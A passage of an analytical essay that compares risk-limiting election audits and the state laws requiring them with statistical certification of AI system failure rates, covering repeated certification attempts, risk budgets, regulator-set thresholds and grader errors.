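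An audit that doesn't stop early hasn't shown that the outcome was wrong. According to *ClipAudit* (2017), BRAVO can be expected to end in a full hand count when the machines overstate a rightful winner's share, as in the 60–40 contest reported as 70–30. The error would waste a lot of work, but the count would still confirm the winner.

The hand count both establishes who won and puts that person in office. An AI tester has no equivalent step, because measuring exactly how often a system fails does not make it fail less often. The table compares the tester's options at a 5% risk limit.

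| Option | Guarantee that remains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the whole pool | A certain answer for that pool | Needs a finite pool with one stored output per item |
| Collect more human labels | The 5% limit, if the test allows further sampling | There may never be an answer |
| Allow a narrower release | The 5% limit, if the tester planned the narrower test beforehand | Evidence for the broad claim may not support the narrow one |
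| Refuse the certificate | No false certificate | Good systems can miss out |
| Test whether the failure rate is too high | At most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the system unfit | Systems near the threshold may remain undecided |

Grading the whole pool is the closest equivalent to a full hand count. Grading 10,000 outputs at one minute each takes about 167 hours. The tester then knows whether the stored outputs meet the threshold, provided the grades are correct. If the outputs don't meet it, someone still has to decide what to do with the system.

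Refusing the certificate is the simplest option, and it can never result in a false certificate. Elections have no equivalent, because somebody has to take office. An unnecessary hand count still confirms the rightful winner, but refusal after an inconclusive test can leave a good system without a certificate. The tester should therefore report that she couldn't certify the system, without claiming that it is unfit.

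A tester who chooses a narrower release after seeing the results has the same problem as one who drops a hazard category that did badly. She can avoid it by fixing the order of releases beforehand, narrowest first, and ending at the first one that fails. *When Does Learning to Stop Help* (2026) uses this approach to choose how early a reasoning model may stop working on a question. It tests settings from cautious to aggressive, each at the full risk limit. For a customer-service system, the order could be billing questions, then all account questions, then all requests. The tester would issue a false certificate only if the first release that truly misses its threshold passed its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

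To show that a system is unfit, the tester can add a second gambler who bets that the failure rate is above the threshold. If she assumes a rate of 10%, each failure doubles her money and each pass multiplies it by 0.947. If the true rate is 10%, she reaches 20 dollars after about 145 items on average. Both gamblers can use the same items and target, because only one of the two claims can be false.

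*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* also allows a verdict in either direction, but uses a general-purpose interval instead of bets. With an observed failure rate of 2% and a threshold of 5%, its formula needs about 3,500 samples, compared with an average of 247 for a well-chosen bet. Neither method guarantees a quick answer when a system's failure rate is close to the threshold, so the tester still needs a deadline and a rule for what to do if the test reaches it without a verdict.

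### Ten attempts at a certificate

Officials audit an election result once, and if the audit doesn't confirm it, they count the ballots. An AI developer who is refused a certificate can make a small change and apply again. If the system is still unfit, each independent attempt has up to a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is up to

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

Each of the ten tests can be perfectly valid. The risk limit covers one attempt, but the public sees only the certificate.

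Developers may also have a financial reason to submit a system they know is unfit. If an attempt costs $50,000 and a certificate is worth $2 million, a 5% chance of getting one is worth $100,000, which is more than the attempt costs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) describes the same problem in drug approval, where high potential profits encourage companies to run trials of doubtful drugs, which raises the rate of false approvals.

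*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that applicants can exploit a regulator who ignores their profit motive, and proposes contracts that cap an applicant's reward according to the strength of the evidence. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies how a regulator should set the p-value required for approval when applicants decide whether to apply. In the example above, a risk limit below 2.5% would make the attempt unprofitable for a developer whose system is exactly at the threshold. But to set such a limit, a regulator would have to know roughly what a certificate is worth, and a stricter limit also raises costs for developers with good systems.

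A more direct remedy is to give each developer a total risk budget for all attempts. The regulator could divide 5% equally among ten attempts, or allow 2.5% for the first and halve the allowance for each later attempt. The halving rule allows any number of attempts while keeping the total below 5%. The table shows the average number of items needed to certify a system with a 2% failure rate against a 5% threshold.

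| Attempt | Risk limit, equal shares | Average items | Risk limit, halving | Average items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 436 | 2.5% | 304 |
| 5th | 0.5% | 436 | 0.16% | 532 |
| 10th | 0.5% | 436 | 0.005% | 818 |

Even the tenth attempt under the halving rule needs only about 3.3 times as many items as an ordinary test at 5%, so a developer who has fixed the system can still get a certificate after repeated failures. The budget has to cover every version of the product and every auditor. Otherwise, the developer can get a new budget by renaming the system or switching auditors.

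Repeated approvals can also let quality decline gradually. If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can raise the failure rate from 2% to 7%. Drug regulators call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical AI and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without error guarantees. Policies that controlled the error rate across updates limited bio-creep while blocking few useful changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that such methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. Testing every version against a fixed threshold also prevents the standard from slipping, but each test still uses some of the risk budget.

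A public log of attempts would let readers take into account that a certificate came after nine refusals, though it wouldn't reduce the 40% chance. The log is complete only if developers can't run the official test in private. An auditor who controls the item pool and registers each attempt before drawing the sample can enforce this for her own tests, but not for a competitor's.

If the model hasn't changed, the auditor can start another session from the old score instead of treating it as a new attempt. If the first session ended with a score of 0.5, the score must then grow 40-fold to reach 20. The total risk stays at 5% however many sessions there are. Starting again at 1 would discard the unfavourable evidence and give the system another 5% chance.

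The auditor can carry the score into another round only if the test allows further sampling and the model, grader and pool stay the same. After any change to the model, she has to restart the score and use the next share of the risk budget, because she may not be able to tell a trivial change from a real one. She also needs fresh items if the developer has seen the old ones, since a developer can fix 20 known failures without improving the system on the rest of the pool.

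## How election audits became law, and what AI law asks for

An auditor that refuses to approve an AI system can't stop the developer from taking it to another auditor, so a limit on repeated attempts has to be legally binding. Risk-limiting election audits became law slowly. The states that now require them differ in which decisions they leave to officials, and those decisions affect how much the audits guarantee.

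### From proposal to statute

MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, updated in September 2026, traces state election audit requirements back to California in the 1960s. Fewer than 25 states had a requirement in 2008, and 44 had one in 2020. Today only Nebraska has none, but its secretary of state still arranges audits. Most states require traditional audits, in which officials check a set share of ballots, precincts or machines.

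In 2009, Colorado became the first state to authorise pilots of risk-limiting audits, and the same law required every county to adopt them later. Legislators wrote in *Risk-limiting audits* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2009) that they chose these audits because they usually take little work when the margin is wide and put more resources into close races. Legislators set a deadline of 2014 and later moved it to 2017, according to *The Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit Project (CORLA) and related work*. Arapahoe County ran the first pilot in 2013.

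Professional bodies supported risk-limiting audits while states were still trying them out. The American Statistical Association endorsed them in 2010, and the US National Academies recommended in 2018 that states adopt them within a decade. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (Shein and Brown, 2021) quotes election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who advised jurisdictions with new voting technology to require audits and to consider risk-limiting ones.

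Five more states, including Georgia and Virginia, began small pilots in 2018 and 2019. VotingWorks (2023), a non-profit that makes audit software, reports that without a legal mandate, most states have struggled to get every jurisdiction to take part.

Texas lawmakers passed two acts in 2021 that allowed five years to prepare for a statewide audit. Section 127.305 of the Texas Election Code (2021) required a pilot starting in November 2022 in at least five counties, including at least one with 500,000 people or more. After each pilot election, the secretary of state had to report to legislators on how it went and whether they should delay the statewide audit. The statewide audit began on 18 November 2026 and covers the US Senate race. The reported margin in that race was nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million ballots (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind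 audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

Legislators could phase in AI testing the same way. Before any developer's approval depends on test results, a pilot would show whether testers can get complete logs and enough graders.

### How many states

The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists 16 states that use risk-limiting audits and gives the legal basis for each. Despite the title, fewer than half of those states require the audits by law.

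| Status in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Law requires the audits | Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas, Virginia |
| Pilot in 2026, requirement from 2027 | Connecticut |
| Officials may choose them | California, Ohio, Oregon, Washington |
| Pilot programme | Indiana, Michigan, New Jersey |
| State conducts them without a specific statute | Pennsylvania |

MIT Election Lab also counts seven states that have adopted the audits, six that have piloted them and three that let officials opt in. The two lists agree if the six pilot states include California, Connecticut and Pennsylvania.

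Other counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. The Texas announcement in Texas Border Business (2026) refers to 16 other states, or 17 with Texas. Homan (2026) called Georgia one of six states with a legal requirement, but she was writing in May, before the Texas requirement took effect. In the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey* (2026), 24% of responding states reported requiring a risk-limiting audit. Judging from the survey's percentages, about 38 states answered, so 24% is about nine states, and those states classified their own audits.

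The number of states that require risk-limiting audits has grown quickly. Ballotpedia's *State of Election Administration Legislation 2023 Year End Report* (2023) counted three at the start of 2023.

### What the laws fix

Colorado's statute requires an audit that limits the risk of certifying a wrong outcome "to acceptable levels", and it leaves the numerical limit to the secretary of state. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) requires publication of the risk limit at least 32 days before the election. For comparison audits, it caps the limit at 5% in statewide contests and 10% in countywide ones. Every participating county now conducts comparison audits, according to the state's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*, so these caps apply to all of them.

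The next table compares Colorado, Texas and Georgia. It uses Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws* and *Texas Audit Laws*, and *Georgia's 2025 PSC runoff RLA confirms accurate vote count* (Homan, MIT Election Lab and Americus Times-Recorder, 2025).

| | Colorado | Georgia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | At most 5% in statewide comparison audits | 5% in a 2025 audit | No figure in the statute |
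| Who chooses the contest | Secretary of state | Secretary of state | Secretary of state |
| Who may watch | The public | The public | Watchers whom candidates appoint |
| Deadline | One business day before counties must finalise their results | Before certification, in the May 2026 audit | Secretary of state sets it; it can fall after certification |
| If the sample doesn't confirm the result | More sampling or a full hand count, whose result is binding | No specific procedure in the statute | Statute is silent |

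Colorado's secretary of state chooses which contests to audit after seeing the preliminary results. Rule 25 lists factors to consider, including how close each contest is and whether county clerks can finish on time. These factors can conflict, because close contests most need an audit but also take the most work. The Texas Senate race was an easy choice because auditing it would take little work. If all 10 million ballots had been split between the two main candidates, BRAVO would confirm the result at a 5% risk limit after about 415 ballots on average. An AI developer who could choose which hazard to test would likewise have a reason to pick one where the system easily meets the threshold.

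An audit's deadline determines whether it can change the election result. Virginia's 2022 law requires officials to finish the audit before they certify the results, according to Verified Voting (2023). Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 598* originally required an audit within 24 hours of the end of counting. Since a 2025 amendment, the secretary of state chooses the date, and the audit no longer has to come before certification. If an audit after certification found that the wrong candidate had won, correcting the result would require another legal route.

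The Texas statute also doesn't specify when officials must move to a full hand count. The Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026) includes a flow chart for county officials in which the state draws more ballots until the audit meets the risk limit. If the reported result was wrong, the state could keep drawing ballots indefinitely, as in the simulated Texas audit described earlier.

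Lovato notes in *Risk Limiting Audits Practical Application* that most American post-election audits have no mechanism for changing the outcome. A procedure can therefore be called an audit without having an audit's most important feature, the power to change the result. An AI law that requires "independent audits" needs to specify what happens to a system that fails.

### A fixed share or a fixed risk

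Pennsylvania's counties must recount a random sample of 2% of ballots or 2,000 ballots, whichever is fewer, after every primary and general election. The Pennsylvania Department of State runs its statewide risk-limiting audit alongside this check. In 2026, Wyoming required counties to hand count 5% of ballots in races for certain offices and compare the results with the machines' totals. *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that all 23 counties told Wyoming Public Radio they had confirmed the machines' accuracy.

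In a risk-limiting audit, officials read as many ballots as they need to keep the risk within a fixed limit. Checks like these instead fix the number of ballots, so the risk varies. Suppose officials draw 5% of the ballots individually at random, compare each with the machine's record and notice every error. If the machines misread k ballots, the chance that officials find none of them is about 0.95^k.

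In the table below, the machines report a lead in a contest that was tied. Each misread ballot moves one vote from the reported loser to the reported winner, so it adds two votes to the lead.

| Ballots cast | Reported lead | Misread ballots needed | Size of a 5% sample | Chance that it misses them all | Sample needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 77% | 450 |
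| 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 | Practically zero | About 600 |
| 10 million | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 500,000 | Practically zero | 49 |

In the small contest, the 5% sample would usually miss the problem. In the largest, officials would read about 10,000 times as many ballots as they needed to find an error. A real risk-limiting audit needs more than 49 ballots because it must also allow for occasional harmless errors, but it would still need far fewer than 5% of the ballots in the largest contest. Many traditional audits sample whole precincts, which is less informative than sampling individual ballots if the errors are concentrated in a few places.

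Pennsylvania's cap of 2,000 ballots reduces the waste in large counties. A county with 500,000 ballots checks 2,000 of them (0.4%), while one with 10,000 checks 200 (2%). The sample size still doesn't depend on the margin. As a compromise, New Mexico and Oregon have tried checking a larger share of ballots when the contest is close.

Fixed-share checks also have advantages. Counties can plan the work before the election, and it can be cheap. Wyoming counties estimated costs of about $70 to $500. Because every county takes part, the check can find a faulty machine even if the fault couldn't have changed a statewide result. A statewide risk-limiting audit of a landslide may draw only a handful of ballots from a small county, too few to reveal much about its machines. Pennsylvania and Texas use both kinds of check, which makes sense because they serve different purposes.

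For an AI failure rate, grading a fixed share of outputs gives testers too few from a small pool and usually far more than they need from a large one. If a rule requires them to grade 5%, a pool of 1,000 gives them 50 outputs. Even if all 50 pass, they can't certify a failure rate below 5%, because that takes 57 straight passes. A pool of one million gives them 50,000 outputs, although certifying a system that fails 2% of the time takes about 247 on average. A fixed share could still help a hospital group look for local problems in each of its hospitals, but it wouldn't limit the chance of falsely certifying a system.

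Legislators don't have to know the sample size in advance. The Texas Election Code's *Rules* (2021) requires the secretary of state to make a rule for the number or percentage of records counties must count, using "widely accepted statistical methods". The secretary can do this with a formula that depends on the margin and the results so far. An AI law could delegate the sample size in the same way, provided someone sets the threshold and the risk limit.

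### What AI laws ask developers to prove

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. This is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems, the system's provider does the check itself. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

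Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compared the EU's approach with those of China and the US federal government. They found that no major framework defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a technical method for verifying it. The US framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also voluntary. Organisations that follow it are meant to set their own risk tolerance before they interpret test results.

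The EU Act comes closest to the election model in Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose. It also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. But the Act gives no value for the failure threshold, no rule for drawing a sample, and no limit on the chance that a bad system passes. One provider could use a failure threshold of 10% and a test with a high chance of error, while another could use 1% and a much stricter test. Technical standards could eventually supply the missing numbers, although Levy and Perl note that almost all current AI standards concern processes.

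Under the Act, general-purpose models face extra duties if their training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold determines which models the duties cover, but it doesn't limit how often those models may fail.

American states have also begun to legislate. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, New York has the RAISE Act on frontier AI models, and California legislators have considered SB 813, on certifying AI systems, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. Levy and Perl's comparison doesn't cover state legislation, so it doesn't establish whether any of these measures sets a failure threshold, a sampling rule or a risk limit. A requirement to hire an auditor wouldn't set them by itself. Even the Texas election statute requires a "risk-limiting" audit without stating the limit.

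### A failure rate set by a regulator

Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and an operating domain before anyone tests a system. The probability serves as the threshold, and the domain is the range of inputs on which the system must meet that threshold. The developer must then show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher than the threshold.

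They separate the two stages because statistics can't determine how much harm people should accept. They compare the acceptable level of harm to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for faster travel. Aviation already sets explicit numbers, such as allowing a critical function like flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours.

This step was much easier for election lawmakers. The threshold in a two-candidate contest is half the vote by definition, so Colorado had to choose only a risk limit. An AI regulator must also choose the threshold. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a certificate can be false by chance, but the risk limit isn't one of the two quantities their regulator fixes. The regulator should fix it too, because a developer who could choose a risk limit of 50% could certify a failure rate below 5% after 14 straight passes.

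Their case study shows how a badly chosen threshold can make certification impossible. It applies aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours to an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The test adds random disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens, to images that the system already classifies correctly. For each image, it records how confident the system becomes in a wrong answer, fits a bell curve to those scores, and calculates the chance of an error. It then averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, to add a margin for sampling error.

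To reduce that margin to one in a billion, with a 1% chance of error, the developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images. Even an ordinary zero-failure test would need 4.6 billion straight passes for the same chance of error. The one-in-a-billion limit is also per hour, while the test gives a probability per disturbed image. For a camera taking 30 images a second, one failure in a billion hours is about one in 100 trillion images.

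The test also starts only from images the system classifies correctly. Suppose the system misses 3% of pedestrians in clear conditions, but adding glare never changes a correct answer. Its failure rate on this test would be zero. That result would be a useful measure of how well correct answers survive disturbances, but a driver also needs to know how often the system misses pedestrians in clear conditions.

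Levy and Perl report that when researchers introduce random typing errors into a language model's prompts, the confidence scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one check, the method was still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact results. That error is small compared with a threshold of 5%, but larger than a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

These problems are with the measuring method, which the regulator could replace. With a threshold of 1% or 5%, an auditor could draw items from the operating domain and use ALPHA, which does not assume a bell curve and counts answers that are wrong from the start. Levy and Perl present their case study as a proof of concept and say that full validation would require testing a deployed system.

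### Who sets it, who pays and who watches

Levy and Perl argue that engineers and developers shouldn't decide the acceptable failure rate alone. They want public deliberation to settle it and standards bodies to then write it into technical standards, which they say no major jurisdiction has yet done. Colorado's method for setting its audit risk limit is a practical model. The legislature required the audit, an official sets the limit publicly before each election, and a rule caps it. The state can therefore tighten the limit as counties gain experience, without passing a new law. A regulator could set an AI threshold the same way, as long as it announced the number before developers submitted their systems.

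Under the proposal, developers have to produce the evidence, whereas counties do much of the work in election audits. Charging developers seems fair because they profit from the certificate, but the bill depends heavily on the threshold. At $10 per human label, a developer whose system fails 2% of the time would pay about $2,500 on average to certify a rate below 5%. One whose system fails 0.04% of the time would pay about $128,000 to certify a rate below 0.1%. If developers also choose their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors.

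Levy and Perl would make the sampling protocol public so that other bodies could repeat a test. They say that a second test either confirms or defeats the original certificate, but a good system can fail the second test by chance. In the 300-item MINERVA test from the previous section, a system with a 2% failure rate passes only 85% of the time, so about one such system in seven would fail. To defeat a certificate, the second auditor has to show that the failure rate is above the threshold.

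Election audits also let outsiders watch the test, which is different from letting them repeat it. In Colorado, the major parties' county chairs nominate the people who examine the ballots, and members of the public roll the dice that choose the sample. People with opposing interests can therefore see that nobody has rigged the draw. An AI audit could give the same role to the developer and to groups that speak for the people its system affects. They couldn't all read private conversations or prompts about weapons, but they could watch the draw and check that the auditor graded every item drawn.

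### One rate for very different harms

A single failure rate can hide a category with frequent failures, like the malware prompts discussed earlier, and it gives every failure the same weight. Suppose 99% of requests to a medical assistant are routine, such as questions about opening hours, and the assistant fails on 0.5% of them. The other 1% are questions about drug doses, and it gives dangerous answers to half of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.995%, which still meets a threshold of 1%.

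Levy and Perl suggest dividing the acceptable failure rate among several types of failure, weighting each type by how often its conditions occur. In the medical example, questions about doses get a weight of only 1%. The regulator could still set a strict limit for them, but the formula doesn't require one, because the weights measure exposure, not harm.

The regulator could instead set a threshold for average severity, using partial-credit scores. But someone would have to decide how many wrong opening times are as bad as one wrong dose, and a low average wouldn't rule out serious harm.

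Separate thresholds are better when some failures are much worse than others. Aviation engineers already set an acceptable failure probability for each function of an aircraft according to how critical it is. For the medical assistant, a regulator might allow a 5% failure rate on questions about opening hours and 0.1% on questions about doses, where an error can injure someone. Nearly all of the grading would then go to the dose questions. The auditor would have to sample them separately, because a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about 100 of them.

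## What happened when election audits were run

Marin, Santa Cruz and Yolo counties in California ran four pilot risk-limiting audits in 2008, before any state had a law about them. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* describes the pilots and concludes that the methods were too complicated for routine use on a large scale. One of the main obstacles was that commercial election software couldn't easily export vote totals in a form the auditors could use.

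A proof assumes that the list of batches and totals is available, so it couldn't have revealed this problem. A trial run on 50 items can reveal similar problems in an AI evaluation, such as logs that split one conversation across several files, or graders who can't open the documents the model was answering questions about.

### What the early audits covered

Colorado ran its first statewide risk-limiting audits in November 2017. Some counties compared individual ballots with machine records, and others used ballot polling. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* notes that the audits covered only contests within a single county, and that the state's software needed more work to handle contests that crossed county lines.

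In its 2018 pilot, Orange County set a risk limit for only some of the contests it examined. San Francisco's pilot in November 2019 was the first for instant-runoff voting. A sample of 200 ballots confirmed the result of the district attorney's race among mail voters, well within a 5% risk limit. The pilot left out in-person ballots, so it couldn't confirm the overall winner.

These trials were useful, but each "risk-limiting audit" covered less than a reader might assume from the term. Similarly, a company could truthfully say it had used an anytime-valid test on its assistant even if it had tested only English requests.

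Georgia's first statewide audit, in November 2020, became a full hand count. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. At that margin and a 5% risk limit, BRAVO would need nearly a million ballots on average, and officials decided to count all of the roughly five million by hand. The count confirmed Biden's win and revealed several thousand ballots that counties had left out of their original totals.

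An AI system that fails on 4.75% of items is equally close to a 5% threshold. Even a tester who knew that rate and bet accordingly would need about 45,000 items on average when sampling with replacement. If her pool has only 20,000 items, she may as well plan to grade them all.

### Pennsylvania, Georgia and Texas since 2024

In recent statewide audits, officials in Pennsylvania and Georgia have compared whole batches of ballots instead of individual ones.

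| Audit | Contest | Hand-counted batches | Differences from the machine count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, November 2024 | State treasurer | 55 | Six or seven, none larger than two votes |
| Georgia, November 2024 | President | 442 | 61 batches differed |
| Georgia, June 2026 | Two runoffs | 401 | Less than 0.01% |
| Georgia, November 2026 | 20 contests | 600 | About 0.02% |

The Pennsylvania batches came from 32 counties and held more than 37,000 ballots. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election* (2024) reports six discrepancies, while a page on the department's website reports seven. Either count is about one discrepancy in every 5,000 to 6,000 ballots.

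In Georgia's 2024 audit, 381 of the 442 batches matched the machine count exactly, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). Because batches are large, a very low error rate could explain the 14% that didn't match. If each batch held 1,750 ballots, the average in Georgia's November 2026 audit, one error in roughly 12,000 ballots would produce that many mismatches. AI testers who report how often two graders agree should similarly say whether they mean on single answers or whole conversations.

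Matching totals can also hide errors. If a machine misreads one of Alice's ballots as a vote for Bob and one of Bob's as a vote for Alice, the batch totals are still right. Such errors don't affect who won, but they matter to a tester who wants to know how good her automated grader is. A grader that misses ten failures and raises ten false alarms still reports the correct failure rate, so she needs to compare the labels item by item.

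The Georgia Secretary of State reports over 99.99% agreement between the hand and machine counts for the June 2026 runoff. In November, the state began a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). The November results come from a weaker source, Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), which names no reporter. It reports a 5% risk limit and 1,050,204 ballots in the audited batches, about a quarter of all ballots cast in the state.

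That is a surprisingly large sample for a method meant to save work, partly because the audits included all 14 congressional races, and a ballot from one district provides no evidence about the race in another. Officials also had to count whole batches. If every contest had a margin of five percentage points, BRAVO would need only about 48,000 ballots for all 20 contests, even if each ballot were used for only one contest. But finding and reading those ballots individually, at 75 seconds each, would take 1,000 hours. Counting a box of ballots is much faster per ballot, so the larger sample isn't necessarily more work. AI testers make the same trade-off when they have graders read a whole long conversation instead of single answers from many conversations.

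For its audit of the governor's race in November 2026, Pennsylvania drew batches from only eight counties. A wider margin may explain why so few were needed. The Pennsylvania Department of State gave counties until 19 November, six days after the dice roll, to finish. The department's *Auditing Election Results* marks the hand counts and the final analysis as complete. *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results* (Wilkie, 2026) reports that every county had certified its results by 24 November, so the audit evidently gave the counties no reason to delay.

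Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that two days after the audit began, counties were still reviewing ballots and there was no result. State law requires officials to publish the result within days of finishing the audit. Radcliffe writes that a full hand recount "may ultimately be ordered if necessary", but the audit statute doesn't specify when one must be ordered.

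### Checking every ballot image

Georgia also separately checks digital images of all its ballots. After the November 2026 election, the company Enhanced Voting examined images of 4.2 million ballots and found discrepancies in 204, or about one in 20,000. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that the check confirmed the outcomes of all 1,155 contests.

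The image check isn't a risk-limiting audit, because nobody draws a random sample of paper ballots and the check can't show whether an image matches its ballot. But it covers a much wider range of contests than the sampling audits, which covered 20. It included small local races that statewide audits are unlikely to reach.

People probably miscounted in most of the roughly 300 cases where the hand counts differed from the machine counts. If the hand-counted ballots were typical, only about 50 of them would have had a discrepancy in the image check, even though that check covered every contest. The image software could also have repeated the original scanners' mistakes, but that would be a less ordinary explanation for so many small differences.

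Georgia's data don't support its officials' further conclusion that marking ballots by hand is inherently risky. Almost all of the 204 discrepancies involved hand-marked ballots, and only 14 involved ballots printed by a ballot-marking device. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) described this "inherent risk" after a similar result in the June runoff. Hand marks are certainly harder to read, but if a device prints a vote the voter never chose, every scanner will read it the same way and no discrepancy will appear.

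AI graders will also tend to agree more about a system that answers in a fixed format. That reduces the work of grading, but it doesn't show that the system fails less often.

### The 388 ballots nobody had counted

The most serious counting error in Georgia's November 2026 election was discovered before the sampling audits started. In Seminole County, about 388 more voters had checked in at polling places than the county reported as having voted. IBTimes UK's *That Is Unacceptable* reports that county officials had failed to upload a memory card. Adding its votes changed the Democratic candidate's 58-vote lead in a state House race to a 262-vote lead for the Republican.

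The state found the error by comparing two totals, the kind of check that belongs in a compliance audit. The 20 sampling audits couldn't have corrected this race because they didn't include it. The 2020 hand count also found uncounted ballots, but only after people had counted millions of others.

The missing ballots were also very different from those already counted, in which the two candidates were almost level. The missing ballots moved the margin by 320 votes, so if all 388 included a vote for one of the two candidates, about 354 went to the Republican and 34 to the Democrat. Missing records often come from one place, one machine or one afternoon, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the average.

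An AI company's logs could have the same kind of gap. If a server that handles long tasks stops saving its outputs, the missing requests will mostly be difficult ones. In a log of 100,000 entries, 388 missing ones could decide the result against a failure threshold of 1 in 1,000, which allows at most 99 failures, though they usually wouldn't matter against a 5% threshold.

The mathematics of Georgia's audit supports a claim only about the counting of the paper ballots in the audited contests. That is much narrower than the claim Focal News quotes from Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, that the audit gave voters "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure". In Seminole County, the votes were safe only because somebody compared the number of voters with the number of ballots.

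### People miscount too

Wyoming's 2026 hand counts, though not risk-limiting, show how reliable human auditors are. Auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies with the machine count and concluded that their own team had caused all ten. Wyoming Public Radio reports that the errors in several counties tended to involve ballots on which the voter chose too many candidates or none. Most counties reported no problems.

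Pennsylvania officials likewise attribute such discrepancies to miscounting or to stray and unclear marks. These explanations are plausible, although officials have an interest in blaming the hand count. If they recount only when the hand count disagrees with the machine, they will correct human errors that created false discrepancies but miss those that hid machine errors.

An AI tester who does this can make a bad system pass. Suppose a system fails on 5% of outputs, exactly at the threshold, and an automated grader catches only two-fifths of those failures, so its estimate is 2%. People who label a sample of the outputs notice two-thirds of the failures the grader missed, which adds two percentage points, and wrongly flag 1% of all outputs, which adds one more. These errors cancel out, so the new estimate is the correct 5%. The tester then asks a second person to recheck every label that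 differs from the grader's. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures, so the estimate falls to 4%, below the threshold.

Each correction was right, but together they made the estimate worse. To avoid this, the second person should also recheck a random sample of the labels that agreed with the grader's, without knowing which ones they are. The tester can then estimate both kinds of error.

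Human error also limits how low a threshold can be. Suppose a system fails on 0.04% of outputs, the threshold is 0.1%, and the tester bets on the true rate. She needs about 12,800 labels on average. If her graders wrongly mark one good output in 5,000 as a failure, which is about how often hand and machine counts differed in Pennsylvania, the measured rate rises to 0.06% and she needs about 59,600 labels on average. Judging an AI output is usually much harder than reading a ballot, so her graders will probably make mistakes more often.

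Kansas had a different problem: vote totals changed even though, according to the state's elections director, the machines had worked exactly as designed. Officials audited close races in November 2026, again without a risk limit. In the contests for governor, attorney general and secretary of state, the winners led by 11,100, 6,900 and 5,600 votes out of about 1.1 million, and the audits moved fewer than 100 votes across the three contests. KMUW's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) reports that some voters had circled a candidate's name or only partly filled in an oval.

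He was probably right, but a scanner that detects filled ovals isn't designed to recognise a circled name. Automated graders can fail in the same way. A program that accepts only the answer "12" will reject "twelve" every time. A tester who checks whether the program follows its instructions will find nothing wrong, so she has to compare its labels with what a competent person would decide.

### What the work cost

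Adam Hamilton won the Kansas Senate race by more than 60,000 votes, but the Libertarian candidate requested a recount of 60 precincts. The recount cost $47,500 and added two votes to Hamilton's total. A private foundation paid for it, and state officials referred the payment to the US Department of Justice because it may have broken federal election law.

By comparison, Orange County spent under $4,000 on its pilot, and several Wyoming counties spent at most about $500 each on their hand counts. These figures cover different kinds of work, so they can't show which method is cheapest. But the Kansas recount shows how expensive a check can be when its size isn't tied to the margin.

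Most of these costs are for reading ballots, but preparation can take more work. In the Rhode Island and Connecticut pilots, creating records of individual ballots took far longer than the audit itself. Pennsylvania's batch audits avoid that step, but its counties still have to prepare a ballot manifest and a spreadsheet of the candidates' totals in every batch. They must do this before the dice roll, when nobody knows which counties will have to count ballots. In November 2026, only eight of the state's 67 counties had to retrieve ballots for the audit.

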